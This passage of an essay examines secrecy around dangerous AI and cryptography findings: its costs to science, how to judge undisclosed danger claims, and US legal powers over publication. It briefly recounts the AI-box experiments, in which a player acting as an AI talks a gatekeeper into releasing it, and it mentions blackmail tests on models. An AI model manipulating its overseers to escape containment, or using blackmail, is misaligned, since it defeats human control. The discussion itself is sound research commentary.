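Because of this secrecy, experts without inside information have to rely on rumors. Those with access are best able to correct false rumors, but if they speak publicly, they risk losing access to information about what Soghoian calls the most significant event of their careers in the field.

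The NSA also has a conflict of interest that IBBIS lacks. It protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so a weakness that endangers American communications may also help it spy. If the NSA had a right to see every finding first, it could exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. In this case it told people to replace the vulnerable methods, which suggests that it put protection first. But Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, and only people with access to classified information can answer that.

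People in other countries use the same encryption as Americans, so an American secret affects people who have no say in how the US government handles it. Britain's cyber agency received a briefing, but a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Kenya has only the public advice. AI companies also employ experts around the world, and if the clearance rules took effect, the companies would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

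### When should the secrecy end?

Software makers usually get a few months at most to fix a flaw, but replacing a whole method of encryption takes far longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. Under an executive order from June 2026, US agencies have until 2035, except that their most important systems must switch by 2030 for the exchange of encryption keys and by 2031 for digital signatures. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards. A promise to publish "after the move to new encryption" could therefore mean almost any date within a decade.

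Even then, publication could do harm. New encryption protects future messages, but not those that an adversary copied years ago. If someone published a practical attack in 2031, a spy agency could use it to read messages it had recorded in 2026. Digital signatures show that a document or program comes from its supposed author. Once devices stop accepting the old signatures, a method of forging them is of little use. An attack that works only on signatures could therefore be safe to publish much sooner than one that exposes stored messages, but a weakness in the mathematics of elliptic curves might allow both kinds of attack.

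The companies could release their findings in stages. They could first name the affected algorithms and say roughly how many steps an attack would take, so that engineers would know what to replace first, without showing anyone how to carry out the attack. Naming the algorithms would probably add little risk now, even if it confirmed or corrected earlier reports, because the *New York Times* and several experts have already pointed to elliptic curves. Before that, it would have shown attackers where to look. The companies could keep the method secret for longer, set a date for reconsidering that decision, and review it earlier if another group publishes the same attack or someone starts using it.

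## What does secrecy cost science?

Grubbs's warning that new restrictions could end independent research in cryptography is a prediction, but economists have measured the effect in other fields when a government, a war or a company cut researchers off from new results. Researchers produced less in each case, and how much less depended on who lost access and for how long.

### How secrecy slows research

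Mistakes last longer when fewer people can look for them. The false alarm about the botulinum toxin, for instance, lasted until other laboratories could test it. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI developers can probably delude themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. If so, outside criticism helps safety research more than it helps capability research.

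Secrecy also makes people repeat one another's work. Suppose that 20 approaches to a problem look promising, and three companies each try ten of them, chosen at random. If they share nothing, on average 12 or 13 of their 30 trials will be repeats, and they will still miss two or three approaches. If they share their results, they can cover all 20 approaches in 20 trials. When MIRI stopped publishing by default, a student planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited agency commented under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) that it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's insights, though the student still thought the policy might be beneficial.

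Some repetition is useful. John Maxwell, another commenter, cited a NASA practice of having three teams write the same software independently, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Separate safety teams could catch one another's oversights, but only if they eventually compare their work.

Secrecy also hurts newcomers, who learn a field by reading its research. Donald Hobson pointed out in the same discussion that many of the people who will make the important discoveries may not be researchers yet. A student who might join MIRI in five years would read its papers to prepare and to find out whether they could do such work. He suggested posting even rough notes once someone was confident they were safe.

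Researchers can also combine published ideas in ways their authors never considered, as happened with Anthropic's work on induction heads in H3. Nobody can plan for such combinations, so a company that withholds a result does not know what it is preventing.

Finally, researchers who cannot publish have little to show an employer or a funder. Bostrom expects this to matter most to the best young researchers, because they gain the most from showing their skill. A secretive organization may therefore struggle to hire them. Organizations that keep their work secret have the same problem. One MIRI-funded researcher thought it fair to judge safety groups only by their public output, which would give a group no credit for progress it kept secret.

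### Secret patents in the Second World War

From July 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep an application secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defense. It issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. The inventors could not publish their work or receive a patent for it, and the orders could keep them from selling it. At the end of November 1945, the office lifted almost all the orders at once.

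Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that common end date to measure the effect of secrecy. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because officials had chosen unusually important inventions. But secrecy orders delayed applications filed in 1940 by about two and a half years and those filed in 1945 hardly at all, so Gross compared early and late secret patents, measuring each against other patents from the same field and year.

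Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later. Patents that officials examined but did not make secret showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The gap was largest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Inventors returned to the secret technologies, but a generation of follow-on inventions was missing.

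Companies were also less likely to patent in a field after the war if a large share of their applications in it had been made secret. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Some of these companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, which would not appear in the data.

Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to patents held by wartime research contractors. This may be because contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, for example with a military supplier, but it may also be because they had the government as a customer. If permission to share was the reason, sharing secret work selectively could avoid much of the harm from secrecy.

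The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. Technical terms from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only in 1945. But officials found secrecy easier to impose than to end. Any one of the four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the office lifted one early, which took two to six months. A wartime official described a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave orders in place.

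The owner of an AI finding loses less by withholding it than inventors lose under these secrecy orders. A company that keeps a training method secret can still sell the resulting model, whereas a company under a secrecy order might be unable to sell its invention at all. So we can infer little about voluntary secrecy from the evidence that companies abandoned whole fields. The missing follow-on work is more relevant, because outsiders cannot build on a method they have never seen, whether a company or the government hid it.

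### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The First World War split scientists into two camps in 1914. Journals from the other side arrived late, organizers canceled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. Citations of recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations of the enemy's prewar work did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the new research, not just refusing to credit it.

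Some fields, such as American biochemistry, had relied on leading work from the other camp, while others, such as American biology, had relied on work from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. The war could have caused such losses in other ways, but the results held up when Iaria and colleagues accounted for disruption in each field and camp, and when they excluded chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

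Withholding one AI paper would do far less damage than this. The war cut scientists off from almost all the research in half of the scientific world, while an AI researcher can download most papers, test rivals' products and hire their staff. However, scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3%. Access to the very best work mattered most, and AI companies have the most reason to withhold that work. Counting withheld papers could therefore understate the loss.

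### Restricted gene data

Research can suffer even when nothing is secret. Around 2000, a public project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing the human genome. Celera disclosed its draft in 2001. Academics could use it freely for noncommercial work, but commercial users had to negotiate a license. These terms covered 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, and they ended for each gene once the project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

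Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests were available for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted medically promising genes first. After adjusting for this, Williams estimated the loss of research and products at 20% to 30%.

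She also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it would be. Papers on the two groups soon appeared at similar rates, but scientists still knew less about the genes released later, by an amount consistent with the permanent loss of one year of research.

Celera's terms resemble those of an AI company that lets people use its model but restricts what they may do with it. The comparison is weaker for hazardous findings, where the owner wants to exclude certain people rather than charge them. Williams also did not measure whether the prospect of selling data had brought Celera into the race and sped up the whole project. Similarly, AI companies might do less research if they had to publish all of it.

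Gross and Williams both found that research recovered after the restriction ended but did not make up the lost time. Whether that is harmful depends on what was withheld. A company that withholds a training method to avoid speeding up the AI race wants less follow-on work, but everyone loses if it withholds a way to detect deception in AI models and less work follows.

### How often do outsiders check safety research?

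Navaie assessed ten published papers on AI alignment: four on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations or remaining risks in some depth.

Ten papers are a small sample. When a study finds no examples among n papers, the upper end of the 95% range that Navaie used is:

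3.84 / (n + 3.84)

None of the ten papers Navaie examined cited such a check, but with so small a sample, up to 27.8% of alignment papers could still cite one. If his planned study of at least 30 papers also found none, that limit would fall to about 11%. Navaie classified all ten papers himself, and nobody has yet measured whether a second person would agree. The test is also hard for a new paper to pass, because other researchers usually replicate a result only after the paper appears.

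The pilot suggests that outside checking is rare, but it does not show that secrecy is the reason. These were published papers, which others could have tried to replicate. Researchers get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment, and that alone could explain the result. Only one paper in ten met Navaie's standard for transparency, so missing material may have contributed, but he had no comparison group of fully open papers.

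As a remedy, he proposes four graduated levels of disclosure. Each lets authors protect dangerous material while giving readers as much of the evidence as possible. The last column of the table is an assessment of what each level leaves unsolved.

| Level | What researchers release | What secrecy still costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, testing procedure and overall results | Little |
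| Public with redactions | The same, without hazardous prompts, model weights or details of attacks | Readers cannot repeat the parts that depend on the missing material |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who test or replicate the work | Newcomers and unvetted researchers cannot learn from it or build on it |
| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the rest later | Outsiders cannot check the withheld part until its release |

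Navaie also wants authors to state whether they had access to models, data or computing power that an outside team would lack. Readers would then know why nobody had replicated a company's result, though replicating it would be no easier.

He thinks academics share code and data earlier than they used to, and that the most worrying cases are increasingly in companies, where the most capable systems "sit behind confidentiality walls". His pilot cannot test this because it surveyed published papers, which leave out results that companies never released. Companies do publish some unflattering findings, such as Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests. But outsiders cannot tell what fraction of the companies' safety results these are, and employees who know may hesitate to discuss it after the dismissals at OpenAI.

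### What closed work was like

Researchers who have worked under secrecy describe both gains and losses. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) compared closed research to the "stealth mode" in which some founders build a company without publicity, and said that isolated people had often done the early work in a science. Ben Pace, commenting on the announcement, found this persuasive but still called secrecy by default a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field. A commenter who knew biosecurity said that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost" in that field too.

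Thomas Kwa, who was at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, later concluded that his team had shared too little (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*). The team, which worked with Nate Soares, had feared that his way of thinking about AI would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities work there. Kwa came to believe they had lacked the evidence for this. As the project produced concrete research directions, he wanted it to become less private so that the team could get feedback.

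In hindsight he put the chance that the way of thinking was useful at 15%. If it was, he guessed a 15% chance that it would spread if the team was careful, and 50% if its members talked to many people without publishing. Together these give a chance of roughly 2% to 8% that it was useful and would spread. At the time he would have put the chance that it was useful at 45%, which triples the result. He added that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance on such questions, though a decision about secrecy could easily depend on the difference.

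Soares replied that he had never been confident that any particular idea of his would work, only that some might speed up capabilities. He also said his agreement left decisions about privacy to the team leader's judgment. Kwa's account is one person's view of a small project, and he did not claim that openness would have made it succeed.

### Openness now and openness later

In his analysis of openness, Bostrom explains how secrecy could be worthwhile despite these drawbacks. He wrote when open approaches "still seemed to be in the ascendant", according to Chatham House, and he expected openness to have different effects over different periods.

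In the short term, publishing existing AI research lets more people use it, and he thought almost any increase in openness would do good. In the longer term, companies might invest less in research if a rule or a strong norm stopped them from profiting from their discoveries. A single company that chose to publish more would probably still speed up progress, partly by reducing duplicated work.

Bostrom worried most about the final stage, when developers are close to building AI that is more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developer will have only a short lead. If making a new system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is finished, a developer with a two-month lead cannot do that work and stay ahead. The same problem arises if safety measures make the system much slower. Openness also makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits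 of AI for itself, which Bostrom counted in its favor, but he judged that closer competition would probably increase the risk of catastrophe overall.

A company could publish its research freely at first and stop when AI becomes dangerous. But Bostrom argued that if it reserves the right to stop sharing, it cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise might have made its rivals less eager to race.

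He concluded that openness about a developer's goals and governance is generally good because it builds trust, and that openness about abilities helps governments prepare but may intensify competition. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much about other things. That condition can be hard to meet, as it was with RLHF.

Leading companies have since made the change from openness to secrecy that Bostrom discussed. They lead open-weight competitors by up to about ten months, which might be enough for his six months of safety work. But closed competitors may be much closer behind, and a company could just as easily spend the time on its next product.

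Defenders of secrecy have a good case for withholding training methods if a developer will use its lead to make its systems safe, but that case does not extend to most of the safety work. If a company keeps its safety work secret too, outsiders cannot correct its mistakes, and competitors who catch up will have powerful systems without the means to make them safe.

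## Why believe a danger that nobody may inspect?

A developer that announces it is withholding a finding as too dangerous can gain prestige, because the announcement suggests that its work is unusually advanced. Customers, investors and governments cannot examine the evidence, so they cannot easily tell a weak finding from a grave one. Researchers can also sincerely overestimate the danger of their own work, so an exaggerated claim is not necessarily a lie.

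### How much an announcement proves

Suppose that AI developers make 100 findings that might be dangerous, and 20 of them really are grave. The developers announce 80% of the grave ones as too dangerous to publish. Through error, caution or a wish for attention, they also announce 30% of the other 80. That makes 16 announcements about grave findings and 24 about the rest, so the probability that an announced finding is grave is:

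16 / (16 + 24) = 40%

The announcement has raised the probability from 20% to 40%, but the announcement is still more likely to be wrong than right. If developers announced 80% of the weaker findings too, outsiders would learn nothing from an announcement.

Now suppose an outside examiner inspects the 40 announced findings. A careful examiner confirms 90% of the grave findings and mistakenly confirms 10% of the others. A lenient examiner, perhaps one afraid of losing access, also confirms 90% of the grave findings but mistakenly confirms 60% of the others.

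| What outsiders learn | Probability that the finding is grave |
|---|---|
| The developer announced it | 40% |
| A lenient examiner confirmed it | 50% |
| A careful examiner confirmed it | 86% |
| A careful examiner did not confirm it | 7% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether an examiner will reject weak findings. They also show that people don't need to be convinced before they act. A 40% chance of a serious software flaw easily justifies installing an update, though it might not justify stopping a field of research.

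### The AI-box experiments

An early dispute about undisclosed evidence began in 2002. Some people thought that a dangerous AI system would be harmless if its makers kept it on an isolated computer and communicated with it only by text. Yudkowsky replied that a system smarter than people would persuade someone to release it, and offered to play the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours but could keep refusing. Yudkowsky promised to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper did not release him. His rules barred real-world bribes and allowed the players to disclose only the outcome.

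He won both games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he later played three more after people offered him thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two. Some readers suspected that he had faked the results. He said only that he had used no special trick and had not bribed anyone.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because he expected skeptics who read them to insist that they would have resisted. He also wanted to spare the players embarrassment. Preventing misuse was not one of his reasons. But without the conversations, nobody can tell whether he found an argument that would work on most people or whether the gatekeepers were unusually easy to persuade. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A reader, Hal Finney, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game. This would have shown how firmly the gatekeeper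 intended to refuse, without revealing how Yudkowsky won.

Other people have since repeated the game. Tuxedage reported winning as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a losing Gatekeeper's account. These accounts make Yudkowsky's wins more believable, but people who volunteer for such a game may not resemble the staff who would guard a real system.

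### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better than its predecessor at attacking software. Anthropic said in its safety report that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of this large increase in capability. About 50 organizations received access through Project Glasswing, a program to find and fix flaws in important software.

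*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser with some of its usual defenses removed, the model wrote working attacks 181 times, while the previous model did so twice. But over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so the team could describe only a few, and it acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify.

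Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he and David Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected that it had shown the public only a "highlight reel" without saying how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. A skeptic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was necessary.

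On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The AI critic Gary Marcus saw this as proof of a marketing routine, which he summarized in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "scare, hype, release." He also pointed out that some of the same people had worked on GPT-2. However, Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, and it added safeguards to Fable 5. The release therefore does not show that the original warning was false.

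#### The evidence that appeared later

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

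In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measured how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to more than three times their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching. In curl, a heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE said that small public models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw may be easier than finding a new one.

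The model may also have lowered the skill an attacker needs. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a user who said that, with less detailed instructions, the model could find more than earlier models could.

Anthropic (2026) eventually published figures on false alarms, reporting that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models by November 2 and confirmed 94.2% of them. This answers much of Schneier and Lie's objection, but Anthropic had hired the firms. Nearly 38,000 findings were candidates for review, and the unreviewed ones may be less reliable. Developers had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12%.

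The danger was therefore real, at least in the model's ability to write attacks. But the critics were right that the public could not have known this from the April announcement alone. The later evidence cannot settle the dispute over motives, because a precaution can be justified and also serve as advertising.

### Cook's doubts about secret breakthroughs

On November 28, 2026, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, the mathematician John D. Cook considered rumors that AI companies were hiding dangerous results in cryptography. Cook (2026) acknowledged one piece of evidence for them: cryptography was conspicuously missing from the many areas of mathematics in which AI had recently helped to prove published results.

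He also gave a reason for doubt. Proving a conjecture that most mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would not break encryption, because an attack requires a new idea. He thought AI might help someone find such an idea, but expected this to take more creativity than settling a conjecture. A week later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

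Cook had only suggested that the rumors might be wrong, and a weakness in encryption does not necessarily provide a practical way to break it. Still, the missing publications turned out to be a better clue than his argument about what AI would find difficult. Such a gap is an example of Bostrom's signaling hazard, but it is weak evidence by itself. The companies might have published nothing on cryptography because they had found nothing interesting.

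### What each remedy proves

Developers can support a claim of danger without immediately publishing the dangerous part. The main methods prove different things.

| Method | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The author had a particular file by a particular date | Whether anything in the file is true |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precisely stated claim is true | Anything outside that claim, and whether the checking software works |
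| Trusted examiner | A qualified person or organization found the evidence convincing | How much the examiner saw, and how independent it was |
| Later publication | Whatever others can confirm by checking the full result | Whether to believe the warning in the meantime |

#### Hashes

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash or make a different file that matches it. In its April post, Anthropic listed 15 hashes of documents describing undisclosed flaws and attacks. It promised to publish each document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the hashes don't prove anything about what the documents contain, and the documents could even be empty.

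By November Anthropic had a public ledger of 7,349 hashes. The dates in it come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted a hash, so an outsider needs an independently saved copy of the ledger to confirm a date. The ledger keeps withdrawn entries and marks them as withdrawn. Otherwise, a company could post hashes of many doubtful findings and later reveal only the ones that proved correct.

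A hash can also give away a very short secret. If a company hashed only the name of a weak encryption algorithm, anyone could hash the names of likely algorithms until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

#### Google's zero-knowledge proof

With a zero-knowledge proof, a researcher can convince others that a claim is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Google used one in March 2026, when it estimated that a future quantum computer could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Researchers had thought it would need about 20 times as many.

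Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions for the attack. Google still wanted to support its estimates, partly because unsubstantiated claims can damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Symbolic Software (2026) considered this a reasonable approach to a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

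Google wrote a program that tests a circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counts the qubits and operations the circuit uses. It then ran the program on its secret circuits and produced a proof that they had passed, which anyone can check without seeing the circuits. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all the tests only about 0.01% of the time. However, the tests cover only one step, which the full attack repeats many times. The estimates of the time and physical qubits the attack needs also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

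The proof also depended on ordinary software. In April the security company Trail of Bits forged one, as it describes in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Bugs in Google's program allowed a fake circuit to hide its most demanding operations. The forgery appeared to need 1,164 qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's most compact circuit, and it passed Google's original check. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits found them only because Google had published the program. The company concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it.

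This method works only for claims that a program can check. A researcher could in principle prove that a secret input crashes a particular program, but not that a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon.

#### Examiners and later publication

When no program can check a claim, a person has to judge it. A British official vouched for the encryption findings, but the public does not know how much evidence his agency saw in its briefing from the NSA. The AI Security Institute's report on Mythos Preview is more informative because the institute ran its own tests and also reported that the model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. People have more reason to believe an examiner's confirmations if it sometimes reports such failures.

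Later publication lets everyone else check too. Researchers used Mythos Preview to find an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes it. Cryptographers can examine that attack without relying on a briefing. Trail of Bits argues that even a sound zero-knowledge proof cannot replace eventual disclosure, because defenders use the technical details and other researchers need them to improve on the work.

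### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

A false alarm gives people reason to think that developers announce more weak findings than they had assumed. In the earlier example, suppose people raise their estimate of that share from 30% to 60%. The next announcement then raises the probability of a grave finding from 20% to 25%, instead of to 40%.

Critics of AI companies use old alarms to dismiss new ones, as Marcus did with GPT-2. Jones (2026) argues in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that the industry raises alarms to advertise the power of its products. Jones also cites earlier alarms when rejecting researchers' warnings about human extinction. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* argues that Anthropic is losing trust because its 244-page safety report included no list of flaws or rate of false alarms.

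These are the writers' opinions. They might have doubted the new warnings anyway, and they did not test whether other people had become harder to convince. The alarm after the encryption warnings in December suggests that many people still take such claims seriously. But the US government had also issued a warning, so people did not have to rely on the AI companies alone.

False alarms can also be hard to identify. The lack of visible misuse of GPT-2, for instance, does not prove that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. A warning that prompts people to fix a problem may look mistaken afterward because the harm never occurs. Developers could make their warnings easier to judge by stating what harm they expect and how likely it is to occur by a given date, and later publishing the outcome. People could then use a developer's record to estimate how often it raises the alarm over weak findings.

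## Can a government forbid publication of private AI research?

In the United States, no general law lets the government forbid people from publishing privately funded research that uses no classified information. The government has narrower powers to classify information in which it has an interest, restrict information about nuclear weapons, keep patent applications secret, control exports and attach conditions to its funding. When none of these applies, it can ask a court to stop publication, which courts rarely do, or ask the researchers to withhold their work voluntarily.

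### Classification and nuclear secrets

Officials cannot classify a preprint just because it alarms them. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. An order from 1978 addressed private research more explicitly. As the House Committee on Government Operations noted in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), officials could not classify the results of private research that revealed no classified information unless the government first acquired "a proprietary interest" in them.

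The government can more easily restrict publication by people who accept access to classified information. Anyone who receives a security clearance signs an agreement not to disclose classified information, and some agreements require approval before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former Central Intelligence Agency officer who had published a book without approval. He had to give up his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

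Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule about government interest. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category includes all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of the nuclear material they need. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official's decision. The restriction lasts until the government removes the information from the category. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the government should do this when publication poses no "undue risk".

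If an AI model worked out a new bomb design from public physics, the design would apparently become Restricted Data immediately. No appeals court has decided whether the Constitution allows the government to control private ideas in this way. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI or cryptography, and the House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography are born classified.

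### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the US government to keep a private invention secret, but only when someone applies for a patent. If the patent office thinks that publishing an application might harm national security, it shows the application to defense agencies. If one of them concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent.

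The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* limits a secrecy order to one year in peacetime, but the patent office renews the order whenever the agency that requested it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the application and any claim to compensation, and may face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

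These limits had done little for inventors by 1980. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors had made only 29 claims for compensation to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders it had requested. Six cryptographic inventions from the 1930s were still secret. Orders continue to accumulate because agencies seldom lift them. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 5,520 were in effect at the end of September 2014, only 97 of them from the previous year.

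An AI company can avoid the act by not seeking a patent. In 1937 the Army itself chose not to seek patents on two inventions by its leading codebreaker, William Friedman, because it considered them too important to describe even in a secret application.

### Export controls

The United States requires a license to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. The Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls exports of military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Explaining a controlled method to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a company may need a license before it shows the method to one of its own foreign engineers.

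The Commerce Department's rules generally exempt information published without restrictions on its further distribution. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lose this exemption if they accept secrecy for commercial or national security reasons, so it usually covers a university team that plans to publish but not a company that guards its methods. The rules could therefore stop a company from sending a controlled method to one foreign partner but let it post the same method online. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication.

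Officials have sometimes restricted open science. In February 1980 the Commerce Department tried to keep foreign scientists out of a California conference on computer technology. It relented after the State Department objected, but set conditions on what participants could share. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes similar restrictions on academic research at open meetings, on the theory that a foreigner in the audience could carry the information abroad.

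### Conditions on funding

The government can also ask for a say over publication when it funds research. In 1980, the National Science Foundation added such a condition to a grant for Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA encryption. He had to report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his co-inventor Ronald Rivest worked, objected to the same terms and negotiated different ones, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

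In 1985 President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, officials should classify it. They may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research of this kind unless a statute allows it.

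The directive gives universities a strong argument against informal demands for secrecy, but a later president could revoke it. It does not cover research that companies pay for themselves. An agency can also design a project with restrictions from the start, in which case the work does not count as fundamental research. Researchers who dislike the terms can refuse the money if they can find other funding.

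### When can a court stop publication?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it is published. American courts are more suspicious of these orders than of punishment after publication, because the orders prevent the public from ever hearing the speech. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not ban prior restraints completely.

The leading case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked, classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, an order blocking publication in advance. The justices wrote nine separate opinions and did not agree on a test for when such an order is justified. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication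 would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The case established that the government cannot stop a newspaper from publishing information merely because it is classified. It did not settle whether a court could block publication under a specific act of Congress, or whether the government could prosecute the newspapers afterward.

Eight years later, a federal judge in Wisconsin did block publication of a magazine article. *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from interviews and public sources. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the judge distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers because the Atomic Energy Act covered this information and because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. But while the magazine's appeal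 was pending, a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November, about eight months after the first court order.

No appeals court ruled on the order against *The Progressive*, so other judges do not have to follow it. The case shows that a judge may block publication of technical information when a statute specifically restricts it and the possible harm is catastrophic. It also shows that such an order can be defeated when others discover the information independently. By the time that happened, the lawsuit had brought the article far more attention than a small magazine could have.

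The third dispute concerned software. In 1978 the Justice Department had privately advised the White House that ITAR was unconstitutional where it required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The department thought required prepublication review might be lawful if it had "precisely drawn guidelines" and proper procedures. Admiral Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, disagreed, and the rules stayed in force.

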